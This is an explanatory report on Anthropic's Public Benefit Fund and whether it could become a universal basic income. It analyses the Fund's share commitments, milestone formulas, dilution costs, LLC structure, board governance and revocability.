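# Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and universal basic income

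## What did Anthropic announce, and what has it to do with basic income?

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (the Fund) is a company through which Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude AI models, plans to hold some of its own shares and use them for public purposes. Anthropic announced the Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. Later that month, a commentator said the Fund could bring about a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every member of a population with no means test or work requirement. Anthropic had not promised a UBI, but it had described the Fund's purposes so loosely that the Fund might pay money directly to large groups of people.

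Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' returns, a stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty gives the directors more room than ordinary directors have to give away shares for a good cause, but it doesn't require them to give anything, so the Fund is voluntary.

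Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its post of 18 October, that "5% of Anthropic's shares will be committed today," subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline, but it is not required to.

Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but only 5 of those 20 percentage points belong to the Fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer from a site whose makers disclose that they build it with Claude, separates what was new in October from what was not. The 20% includes the co-founders' older pledge to donate 80% of their own holdings. It also includes shares that employees pledge to charity and that Anthropic matches, a scheme in which about half the staff take part. Anthropic did not say how the other 15 or so points divide between founders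 and staff, but they don't add to what the Fund could pay.

The Fund is meant to let Anthropic pursue its mission in ways beyond the work it does inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it "might explore" two of these, "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". A direct distribution gives money or shares straight to people rather than through a charity or a government. Anthropic did not name the populations, the sums or a starting date. Safety research, applied biomedical research and cheap access to Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions will stay inside the company because they have some commercial value as well as a public benefit.

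Anthropic gave the effect of AI on jobs as one example of a problem the Fund could take on. The company argued that AI may create enormous wealth and still leave many workers insecure. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem, but said that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed", and that the Fund would be versatile enough to try them. Anthropic also chose a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of private company, over a registered charity so that it could move between different forms of giving. It ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

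### How close is a "direct distribution" to a basic income?

People use "basic income" for many kinds of cash help, which causes much of the confusion about the Fund. The strict definition has five parts, and the table compares each with what Anthropic has stated.

| Part of a UBI | What it means | What Anthropic has stated about the Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | The payment recurs, for example every month | No schedule. A single grant would fit the wording |
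| Cash | People receive money and spend it as they like | Probably compatible, but a "distribution" could also consist of shares |
| Universal | Every member of the population receives it | "Specific populations", which suggests selection |
| Unconditional | There is no means test and no work requirement | Nothing. The example of job disruption hints at a condition |
| Individual | Each person gets a separate payment, not one per household | "Direct" fits, but Anthropic has not chosen between persons and households |

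On a strict count, the stated purpose does not clearly meet any of the five parts. It is compatible with cash payments to individuals and leaves open whether they would be regular. The main difficulty is with the third and fourth parts.

A payment to a "specific" population may still count as universal, because every basic income is universal only within some population. Suppose Anthropic sent the same sum each month to every adult in one county, rich or poor, working or not. Within the county, the payment would have all five parts, and most people would accept calling it a local basic income. Now suppose Anthropic instead paid everyone who had lost a bookkeeping job to AI. That is also a specific population, but people enter it only by losing a job and may well leave it by finding another, so the choice of recipients makes the payment conditional. It would look more like unemployment insurance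 than a UBI.

Both schemes fit Anthropic's phrase. The company's one example, instability for workers, fits the second better, since money for that problem would naturally go to the workers who have it. But this is a guess about Anthropic's intentions, and the company could just as well conclude that identifying the victims of AI is hopeless and that paying everybody in an affected place is simpler.

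The definition also does not require the payer to be a government, and it sets no minimum amount. Both omissions support the case for calling the Fund a basic income. A private company that paid every resident of a country a monthly sum would be paying a UBI, however odd the arrangement. Ten dollars a month for everyone would qualify, though it would be of little use to someone who had lost a salary. So a critic cannot dismiss that case merely because the Fund is private or its payments might be small. The objection has to be that Anthropic has not said it would pay everyone, regularly, or without conditions.

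### Where the basic-income reading came from

The term does not appear in the passages where Anthropic sets out what the Fund is for. It was missing from early news coverage too. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, quoted the line about direct distributions and the example of labour-market effects, and left it at that. (The story also left out the condition of stockholder approval, so a reader who relied on it would have thought the commitment firmer than it was.)

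*Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed "mechanisms such as universal basic income" in an essay published on 10 June, in case AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently. The company announced the $200 million for research on the same day, and cited it again in October.

A reader of both announcements could reasonably suspect that the Fund's designers had basic income in mind. In June Anthropic's chief executive named basic income as a response to lasting job loss. In October the company set up the Fund, gave job disruption as its example, called for something bolder than research and raised the possibility of paying people directly.

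However, the basic income that Amodei described in his June essay would be funded by taxes, either on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He was proposing what governments should do with tax money, and a company giving away its own shares is a different mechanism with a different payer. The essay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leadership takes basic income seriously, but weak evidence about what the Fund will do. It could even be read as evidence against the suspicion, since Amodei was willing to use the term "basic income" in June and Anthropic chose a vaguer one to describe the Fund.

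On 30 October, The Blaze, a conservative American news site, explicitly linked the Fund to basic income. In *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund*, Laidlaw (2026) presented the Fund as the latest example of AI leaders telling the public that their products will take all the jobs and that an allowance will replace wages. He wrote that Anthropic was now moving ahead with a fund that "could make UBI a reality", provided it cleared "one massive hurdle". The hurdle is that the company is losing money. If the losses continue, he argued, investors will leave and the Fund will fail.

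The headline and the article make different claims. The article's phrase "could make UBI a reality" describes a possibility, which is hard to refute from Anthropic's wording. The headline presents this as a plan, attributes it to "Big Tech" as a whole, and gives the Fund a name that Anthropic did not use when describing the Fund's purposes.

Laidlaw also defines UBI differently from the strict five-part test. He describes it as a welfare programme in which citizens receive a regular payment, probably from a federal or state agency, that covers the cost of living. His description is looser in that it does not mention means tests or work requirements, but much more demanding in that the payment must be large enough to live on. The choice of definition therefore greatly affects what the Fund would have to achieve. A token sum for everyone might pass the five-part test but fall short of Laidlaw's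 description. A casual reader might also think his description covers a generous monthly payment to laid-off workers, even though that might fail the five-part test.

Laidlaw's argument also has a gap, because it treats the company's finances as the one great obstacle between the Fund and a basic income. If Anthropic became enormously profitable, the Fund would be more valuable, but the company would still have no stated intention to pay everyone. Financial strength may be necessary for a UBI from this source, but someone at Anthropic would also have to decide to use the Fund that way rather than for medical charities, retraining or any other public benefit.

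### From the announcement to the stock market

The events that bear on the Fund fall within about six months:

- **10 June 2026:** Amodei publishes his essay, and Anthropic commits $200 million to research on AI and the economy.
- **18 October:** Anthropic announces the Fund and the 5% commitment, subject to stockholder approval.
- **26 October:** Anthropic files its S-1. In it, according to Token Runner, the company states that it has already contributed about 847 million shares to the Fund.
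- **30 October:** The Blaze publishes Laidlaw's article.
- **18 November:** The SEC declares the registration effective, which clears the way for the sale.
- **19 November:** The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after a sale to the public at $83 each. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion.
- **20 November:** Anthropic (2026) announces that the offering has closed. The company received about $91.6 billion from it before fees, and a further $26.0 billion or so from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

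The money raised in November went to Anthropic, not the Fund. But the listing put a public price on the Fund's shares, which were worth about $70 billion at $83 each.

On 18 October, the 5% contribution still depended on stockholders' approval. Eight days later, by Token Runner's reading of the S-1, the shares were in the Fund, but the filing did not mention a vote, and Token Runner could not confirm that one had taken place. Stockholders may have approved the transfer by written consent, which Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally allows without a meeting. A company that was still private could have gathered the signatures within the week. Anthropic may also have found that it could proceed without their approval. Either way, Anthropic has told investors in a securities filing that the transfer happened, and a false statement there would carry legal penalties, so it is fair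 to treat the 5% as contributed, although it is unclear whether stockholders approved it.

That transfer and the pledge to keep the Fund's Anthropic shares out of politics are the firm parts of the plan, although Token Runner found the pledge in the October post and not in the S-1. Under the S-1, Anthropic's board decides on the Fund's giving until it approves a governance structure, and the Fund's shares can be sold or donated in the meantime.

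The further 2% additions are only possibilities, as are the nonprofit donations and direct distributions, which Anthropic has said only that it might explore. In October it committed to publishing more about the Fund's structure and governance in the coming months. A UBI is more speculative still. Laidlaw inferred it from the possibility of direct distributions, and it would require Anthropic to make regular payments rather than one-off grants, and to pay a whole population rather than a selected group.

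## How many shares would the Fund get, and when?

The Fund starts with 846,840,960 Class N shares, which made up 5% of Anthropic's fully diluted total on 30 June 2026. That total includes existing shares and those that people could still acquire through options and similar rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class N holders the same rights as holders of ordinary Class A shares except in voting and conversion, so the Fund has an equal claim on profits but no general vote.

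The Fund's number of shares is fixed, but its percentage stake shrinks when Anthropic issues new shares. In November Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion new shares to the public and to seven technology companies. If the June total already included the Fund's shares and nothing else changed, those sales reduced its stake to about 4.6%. The stake's dollar value changes much faster. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it at about $50 billion at the latest private funding price. It was worth about $74 billion by the close on 23 November, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

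### How the 2% steps work

According to the October post, the board could add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out three days later that the post didn't give the baseline. "Every 50% increase" also has two possible meanings. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the first three steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline. If each step is 50% above the previous one, they come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times.

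If B is the baseline and V is the company's value, the number of steps is:

- **Additive:** floor((V/B − 1) / 0.5)
- **Compounding:** floor(ln(V/B) / ln 1.5)

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The logarithms count how many times B has to grow by half to reach V.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written audit of the announcement, applies both readings to an assumed baseline of $965 billion. That was Anthropic's valuation in its May 2026 private funding round, though Anthropic never named it as the baseline. If the company's value then reaches $2 trillion, 2.07 times the baseline, the additive formula gives 2.14, which rounds down to two steps. The compounding formula gives 1.80, which rounds down to one, because the second step would need about $2.17 trillion. The Fund could therefore receive up to 4% more of the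 company under the additive formula and up to 2% under the compounding one, a difference of roughly $40 billion. The gap widens with faster growth. At ten times the baseline, the additive formula gives 18 steps and the compounding formula gives 5.

The S-1 settled the question eight days after the announcement. According to Token Runner's account of the filing, the milestones compound: the board may issue up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the public offering price. The offering price was $83, so the first milestone is $124.50.

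The table shows the most the Fund could hold at each milestone. It assumes that the Fund starts from 4.6% and keeps all its shares, that the board always adds the full 2%, and that Anthropic issues no other shares. The company values are based on November's total of about 18.35 billion shares.

| Milestone | Share price | Approximate company value | Most the Fund could hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
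| Starting point | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 4.6% |
| First | $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 6.5% |
| Second | $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 8.3% |
| Third | $280.13 | $5.1 trillion | 10.1% |

Token Runner's figures are a little higher, roughly 7%, 9% and 11%, because they start from 5% and add two points each time. Each new batch of shares also increases the total number of shares, so if the Fund begins with a fraction f of the company, it holds 1 − (1 − f)/1.02^k after k full steps.

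With the real baseline, a $2 trillion Anthropic would trigger nothing, since that value works out at about $109 a share.

The S-1 also replaced "the company's value" with the share price, and the two can diverge. Between the May funding round and the public offering, Anthropic's value rose about 55%, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion. Sataua's figures imply a May price of about $59 a share, so the price rose only about 41%. Much of the difference came from Anthropic selling new shares, which adds cash to the company without making each existing share worth more. The same growth would have counted as a step under the October wording but not under the S-1. The price test is fairer to stockholders because Anthropic can't reach a milestone just by raising money.

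The closing price must also have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must be above it too. Anthropic's first three closing prices were $97.17, $88.91 and $87.64, all below the first milestone of $124.50. Since none of those days counts towards the 90, the first step can't come before April 2027, and the price would have to rise 42% from the third close to reach the milestone. At $124.50, the step would give the Fund 2% of the company, or about 367 million shares worth some $46 billion. That is about two-thirds of what the Fund's whole stake was worth at the offering price.

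### What Anthropic has left open

The board "may" add "up to" 2%, so it can also add less, or nothing. The rule as Token Runner quotes it has no cap on the Fund's total stake and no end date. It doesn't cover whether the board could later use a milestone it had skipped, or whether the Fund would have to return shares if the price later collapsed. Anthropic has promised further details, which would need to fill these gaps.

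It is unclear whether or when the stockholders voted. On 21 October EconoTimes described Anthropic as still seeking their approval. If that was right, any vote took place in the five days before the S-1 reported the transfer, but later coverage gives neither a date nor a result. Some of that coverage did not reflect the filing. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story of 22 November, Pollard (2026) still wrote that the company "plans to dedicate" the 5%.

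For people who bought shares in November, the vote matters mainly as a precedent. In the October post, both the 5% and the 2% additions were "subject to stockholder approval," but the S-1 leaves future contributions to the board's discretion. New stockholders may therefore never vote on any of the Fund's shares, including those that would dilute their own stakes.

### Who pays for the Fund's shares?

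When a company creates new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Suppose a company has 100 shares and wants a fund to end up with 5% of the enlarged total. It has to create about 5.26 shares (5/0.95) rather than 5, because the new shares count towards the total. Someone who owned 1 share in 100 now owns 1 in 105.26, or 0.95%.

Anthropic's numbers fit this pattern if its June total included the Fund's shares, because 846.8 million is 5.26% of the remaining 16.09 billion. If the total left them out, the company issued exactly 5% of the existing number and the Fund ended up with about 4.76%. The S-1 sets the later steps at up to 2% of the share count at the time.

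The November offering also diluted existing shareholders, but the buyers paid the company $83 a share, so each owner held a smaller percentage of a more valuable company. The Fund paid nothing for its shares, so they dilute the other owners without adding to the company's value.

The cost of the first 5% fell on those who owned Anthropic in October: the co-founders, the staff, and outside investors such as Amazon and Google. People who bought in November, after the transfer, could read the S-1 and factor the Fund into the price they were willing to pay. The cost of any later step would fall on everyone who owns shares then, including the November buyers. Amazon and Google would bear large parts of it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives their holdings after the offering as 14.6% and 13.4% of the outstanding stock.

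One step would reduce an individual stockholder's gain only slightly. Someone who bought at $83 and saw the price reach $124.50 would have a gain of 50%. If the board then gave 2% to the Fund and the share price fell in proportion, the shares would be worth about $122, and the gain would be 47%. Because the steps depend on the price, Anthropic would ask stockholders for more only after they had done well.

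According to Token Runner, the S-1 treats the Fund's shares as legally outstanding, but the company's accounts leave them out for as long as the Fund holds them. This is because stockholders own Anthropic, Anthropic owns the Fund, and the Fund owns the shares, so the stockholders still indirectly own the shares' value. If Anthropic cancelled the shares now, the other owners would be back where they started. They lose the value for good only when the Fund gives shares to someone outside the company, or sells them and gives away the money. Investors who expect that to happen may pay less for the stock before it does.

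### Should a company give away its owners' shares?

In *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI*, published on the conservative site Townhall the day after the announcement, Bolt (2026) objected that the company's job was its product, not furthering the "public good."

A serious argument for this is that stockholders who want to give money away can sell some shares and choose a charity themselves. When the company gives on their behalf, they lose that choice, and the managers get the credit for giving away other people's property. Anthropic could also have used the shares to hire researchers or pay for computing capacity, which might have done more for its product and conceivably for the public.

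Anthropic can answer legally that, as a public benefit corporation, it never promised to put returns first. Delaware's statute protects a director's decision about how to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A gift of 5% would very probably meet that standard, because the company's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity.

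In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, said that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they did not trust him with the public square. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

However, the board's legal authority to make the gift doesn't make the gift wise. The right to enforce the balance also belongs to stockholders, so a large enough group of them could sue over the Fund, but a worker who lost a job to AI could not sue Anthropic for failing to set one up. In the same ABC News article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic made this gift shortly before a record share sale, when the gift cost about as little as it ever will.

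Anthropic's two other replies are weaker. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that public benefit doesn't conflict with commercial success in most day-to-day decisions. That may be true, but the two are most likely to conflict in the Fund, because Anthropic keeps work with some commercial value inside the company.

Anthropic's other reply, in the October post, was that technology companies commonly promise their executives ever larger share awards as the company grows, and that it was "instead directing that equity to the public benefit". If Anthropic would otherwise have made such awards, stockholders lose little, because their shares would have been diluted anyway. But Anthropic hasn't shown that it would have made them. The comparison also fits the 2% steps, which depend on growth, much better than the initial 5%, which didn't.

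### What is in the "roughly 20%"?

Anthropic did not say how the "roughly 20%" of shares that it says will go to the public good is divided, but figures published since then allow an estimate of the split.

Sataua reports that the seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. Eighty per cent of that is 1.35 billion, or 8% of the June total. Canelakes cites estimates by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares. At $95 a share, the pledged and matching stock comes to some 800 million shares, or 4.7%. With the Fund's 5%, the sum is nearly 18%. Rounding, earlier donations or low estimates could account for the rest.

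| Part | Estimated size | Who holds the shares | Who picks the recipients | How binding it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Fund | 5% | A company that Anthropic wholly owns | Anthropic's board, for now | Anthropic has transferred the shares but still owns the company that holds them |
| Co-founders' pledge | 8% | The seven co-founders | The co-founders | Not legally binding |
| Employee pledges and match | 4.7% | Employees and Anthropic, until they donate | Employees, it appears | Firm once a charity has the shares; before that, it depends on the programme's terms |

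The co-founders' pledges are the largest part and the least certain. At the offering price they were worth $112 billion, compared with $70 billion for the Fund. Canelakes reports that the S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles.

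It would still be embarrassing for the co-founders to back out. They have made the promise in public and repeated it in a securities filing, and Amodei argued in a January essay that the thing to fear is "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". They also have less reason to back out than most founders would, because they can give the shares away without losing their say in the company. According to Sataua, each can keep a part in the co-founders' joint voting control with as little as 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the offering. None of this obliges them to give the shares, though, so a cautious reader would treat the 8% as an intention.

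Under the employee programme, Anthropic gives three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 3,000, so 4,000 go to charity. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, so most of the pledged stock seems to qualify for the higher rate.

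The match has the same effect on other stockholders as the Fund does. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* drew attention to this cost before the offering. The co-founders and employees bear the loss from their own pledges, because they are giving away shares that already exist. On these estimates, a little over 8 of the 18 percentage points come from stockholders in general, and a little over 9 come from the co-founders and employees themselves.

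Little of the stock can be sold or given away yet. Most employees face a lock-up, which bars them from selling for up to 180 days after the offering, and Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, although it frees some of their shares around halfway through. Even after the lock-ups end, a working charity might not receive the money soon, because employees can give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor recommends the grants. Donors can't take back what they put in these accounts, but the accounts don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

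## Who controls the Fund, and how would its shares become money?

The Fund has no minimum payout. Anthropic's board decides what the Fund pays, when and to whom. By late November the Fund had given nothing away, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*.

### Why an LLC?

Anthropic chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) because an LLC is more flexible. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code mainly covers private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which raise it from many donors. Both accept restrictions in return for tax relief.

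| | LLC | Private foundation | Public charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly payout | No minimum | About 5% of investment assets | No general minimum |
| Shares in one company | No limit | Usually no more than 20% of the votes, counting those of insiders | Generally no limit |
| Payments to individuals | Anyone, for any lawful reason | Must serve a charitable purpose; scholarship schemes need advance approval | Must serve a charitable purpose |
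| Politics | Only ordinary lobbying and election law | No election campaigning; heavy tax on most lobbying | No election campaigning; limited lobbying |
| Disclosure | No annual public return | Annual public return listing assets and every grant | Annual public return listing larger grants to organisations |
| Tax | No deduction for funding it; the owner owes any tax on its income | Donors can deduct gifts within limits; small tax on investment income | Donors can deduct gifts, often within looser limits |

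The row on individuals matters most for a basic income. A charity can hand out cash, and GiveDirectly, a US public charity, has paid every adult in some Kenyan villages. But it has to show that the payments serve a charitable purpose such as relieving poverty, which is easy in a village where nearly everyone is poor but would be much harder in San Francisco, where a payment to every resident would also go to millionaires. An LLC doesn't have to show this, so it is the best of the three forms for a payment without a means test. This modestly supports the basic-income reading, although the same freedom suits many other uses.

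The limit on shareholdings could also have caused trouble. A private foundation may hold a large block of nonvoting shares only if its insiders, including the people who control a corporate donor, have no more than 20% of the company's voting power. Otherwise it generally has to cut its stake to 2% within five years. Tax rules measure voting power by the ability to elect directors. Anthropic's co-founders have 50.1% of the vote for three of the seven board seats, which gives them about 21.5% of the voting power before counting their ordinary shares. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company, so a foundation might have been possible, but Anthropic's lawyers would have had to show that unrelated people do control it.

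A public charity would have avoided both the payout rule and the limit on shareholdings. But a public charity normally needs broad public support, so a fund with one corporate donor would struggle to qualify.

The Fund is a wholly owned LLC, which federal income tax rules normally treat as part of its owner, so Anthropic got no charitable deduction for moving shares into it. Under the same rule, if the Fund sells the shares, the tax authorities would normally treat the sale as Anthropic selling its own stock, and a company owes no tax on that.

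### What happened at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

The best-known philanthropic LLC is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI). Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set it up in December 2015 and promised it 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, over their lifetimes. When critics suspected the couple of avoiding tax, Zuckerberg replied that they got no tax benefit from the transfer and wanted an LLC so that they could make grants, invest in companies and take part in policy debates.

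CZI has done all three. It has granted billions of dollars, much of it for biomedical science. In 2016 it led an investment in Andela, a company that trained African software developers. Its advocacy arm spent millions of dollars supporting a 2020 California ballot measure to raise taxes on commercial property.

Facebook, now Meta, paid no dividend until 2024, so CZI depended on share sales for its money. In September 2017 Zuckerberg announced that he would sell between 35 million and 75 million shares over 18 months, mainly to pay for CZI's work. The Fund will probably have to sell shares to raise cash too.

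CZI publishes a searchable list of its grants, which the law doesn't require of an LLC, but outsiders know much less about its investments and total assets. Its priorities have also changed with those of its owners. In 2025 it wound down its funding for social advocacy, and a school for low-income families that Chan had co-founded, and that relied on CZI's money, announced that it would close. A private foundation could have made the same choices, since foundations don't have to renew grants. But unlike an LLC, a foundation can't return its assets to its donors.

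The Fund is a weaker arrangement than CZI in one respect, because it belongs to a company whose other stockholders would be better off if it never gave anything. Zuckerberg and Chan were giving away their own fortune, and nobody else stood to gain if they stopped.

### Who decides what the Fund does?

Anthropic's board has seven seats. As Zinner explains, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through an LLC, and it carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats if they agree. The Class A shares, including those the public bought in November, carry the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold only nonvoting Class N shares.

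If the board decides by simple majority, the four Trust-elected directors could settle any question about the Fund by voting together. But the Trust itself only chooses directors, and Anthropic has not announced any role for it in approving grants. The trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and one of the five seats was vacant when the final prospectus came out.

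Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the co-founders to largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. This is compatible with Zinner's account, since the Trust can ordinarily choose most of the board, but the co-founders and staff can override it in a serious conflict. The co-founders will probably get the Fund they want unless the Trust-elected directors object strongly.

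That could change when the co-founders leave. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), their extra votes pass to ordinary stockholders once fewer than three of them remain in their LLC. Those stockholders would elect only a minority of the board, but they would have more reason than the co-founders to see the Fund as a cost.

Faisal reports that Anthropic has described the Fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. However, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic's directors control the Fund.

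Anthropic has disclosed little about the Fund's management since October. It has named no managers or recipients and has set no payout rule. According to EconoTimes, the company has promised a public benefit report and details of the Fund's governance.

Delaware already requires every public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least once every two years. The statement covers the company as a whole, so Anthropic could comply without listing the Fund's grants. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish quarterly accounts. If the Fund gave away several billion dollars, investors would probably learn this from the accounts, but they might not learn who received the money.

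### Could a later board change its mind?

If a new board regretted the commitment, it could do nothing, since the Fund has no payout deadline. It could also change the Fund's purposes, because the sole owner of a Delaware LLC can normally rewrite its operating agreement, the contract that governs how the LLC runs. Or it could dissolve the Fund, take back the shares and cancel them, which would undo the dilution.

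Securities law would not prevent this. Anthropic's statements about the Fund had to be true when it made them, but a company can change its plans later as long as it doesn't mislead investors about the change.

Charity law would probably not help either. A state attorney general can sue the directors of a charity who misuse its assets, but the Fund isn't a charity, and nothing Anthropic has published places the shares in a charitable trust. Courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity that spent money relying on it, but Anthropic has so far made no promise to any particular recipient.

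That leaves the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Stockholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which an investment fund or a rich sympathiser could easily afford.

Only stockholders can sue, and most have little motive to, because they would gain if the board cancelled the Fund's shares. If a public-spirited stockholder sued anyway, the court would defer to the board's decision if it was informed and disinterested. The board could also argue that Anthropic would do more good by spending the money on its own safety research, and the duty to balance interests doesn't favour the Fund over that.

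So no law clearly prevents a later board from slowing, redirecting or ending the commitment. The Trust-elected directors might refuse to agree, and the change would embarrass the company, perhaps greatly, but a board in financial trouble might accept the embarrassment.

Anthropic could close most of these gaps through the LLC's operating agreement, which Delaware courts generally enforce as written. The agreement could require the Trust's consent before any shares go back to Anthropic, appoint an independent manager or set a minimum payout. Without such terms, the gift becomes irrevocable only as shares or cash leave the Fund. Anthropic has not published the agreement.

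### Following one share to a recipient

The Fund has 847 million shares, priced at $83 each in the public offering. While the Fund holds them, they are Class N shares, which have no vote "except as otherwise required by law", according to Anthropic's S-1. Delaware law requires a vote in a few cases, such as when a change to the company's charter would harm one class of shares in particular.

The Fund almost certainly couldn't vote even then. Under Section 160(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's shares can't vote if they belong to the company itself or to another corporation in which it holds a majority of the votes for directors. They also don't count towards a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part for a vote to be valid. Without this rule, directors could issue shares to a subsidiary and use its votes to keep themselves in office. The section refers to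 corporations and the Fund is an LLC, but Delaware courts have interpreted the section by its purpose, and an LLC subsidiary would pose the same danger.

The Fund's shares are still legally outstanding, which explains why published figures for its stake differ. Vonk puts the stake at 6.5% of all stock, while Anthropic puts it at 5%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) quotes the filing's total of 13.09 billion outstanding shares, which leaves out about 2.8 billion that employees and others could still receive. The Fund holds 6.5% of the 13.09 billion.

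Anthropic's consolidated accounts combine the parent company with everything it controls. They leave out the Fund's shares, as if the company had bought them back. If the share price doubles, the Fund can give away twice as much, but Anthropic records no profit from the increase.

The share also produces no income. Vonk quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future". Even if it did pay one, the dividend on this share would go from Anthropic to its own subsidiary, and the group would have no more money. A typical endowment can spend the dividends and interest from its many investments, but the Fund's only known asset is Anthropic stock. The Fund could borrow against the shares, but it would have to repay the loan, and Anthropic hasn't promised to put in cash. To pay anyone, the Fund will in practice have to sell shares or give them away.

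| Event | What happens to the share | Effect on Anthropic's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Fund holds the share | It has no vote and pays no dividend | None |
| The Fund sells it for $83 | It generally becomes a Class A share with one vote | Cash and stockholders' equity rise by $83; profit doesn't change |
| The Fund then gives the $83 to someone | The buyer keeps the share | Cash falls by $83, and so does pre-tax profit |
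| Or the Fund gives away the share itself | The recipient generally gets a Class A share | Pre-tax profit falls by the share's market value; no cash leaves |

To pay out $1 billion, the Fund would need to sell about 12 million shares at the offering price, or 1.4% of its holding. Because the Fund is part of Anthropic, it would probably have to either register a public sale with the SEC, much as the company would to issue new stock, or find private buyers.

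The timing of the expense could put pressure on the board to delay gifts. Anthropic could move $70 billion of stock into the Fund without reducing its profit, because the shares stayed inside the group. The expense comes when the Fund makes a gift, and it appears in the quarterly results that investors use to judge the company.

If the Fund gave people the shares themselves, it would not have to find buyers, and recipients who kept their shares would benefit from Anthropic's growth. But every recipient would need a brokerage account and would bear the risk of a fall in the price. Anthropic's share price fell about 8.5% between the close of its first day of trading and the close of its second. People who need help with rent would probably sell at once, so receiving shares would have no advantage for them over receiving cash.

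Both routes turn a nonvoting share into a voting one. This makes little difference while the Class F share gives the co-founders a majority of the general vote. After that majority lapses, a large gift of stock to a friendly nonprofit could help the company's managers, because the nonprofit could vote the shares in their favour.

### What does the pledge on politics cover?

Anthropic pledged in October to use "none of the Anthropic equity held by the LLC" for lobbying or political giving. A fair reader would take this to include cash from selling the shares, since a political group would normally want cash. But the wording leaves this unclear and doesn't mention any other money the Fund might hold.

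The pledge also doesn't restrict political spending by Anthropic itself, or by its co-founders and employees with their own money. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and it could make another such gift without breaking the pledge.

Grants to nonprofits are harder to classify. US public charities may do some lobbying, so a charity that received general support from the Fund could spend more of its other income on influencing legislation. Anthropic could forbid lobbying with the grant, but it couldn't easily stop the charity from shifting other money to lobbying. Policy research and public education usually don't legally count as lobbying, even when they help the company's case.

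Direct payments could have political effects. If the Fund paid every household in a county where Anthropic wanted to build a data centre, the payments might change local opinion more than lobbying or campaign donations would, even though they would not usually count as either. There is no sign that Anthropic plans to do this, but a rule for choosing where to make payments, published in advance, would guard against it better than a ban on political giving.

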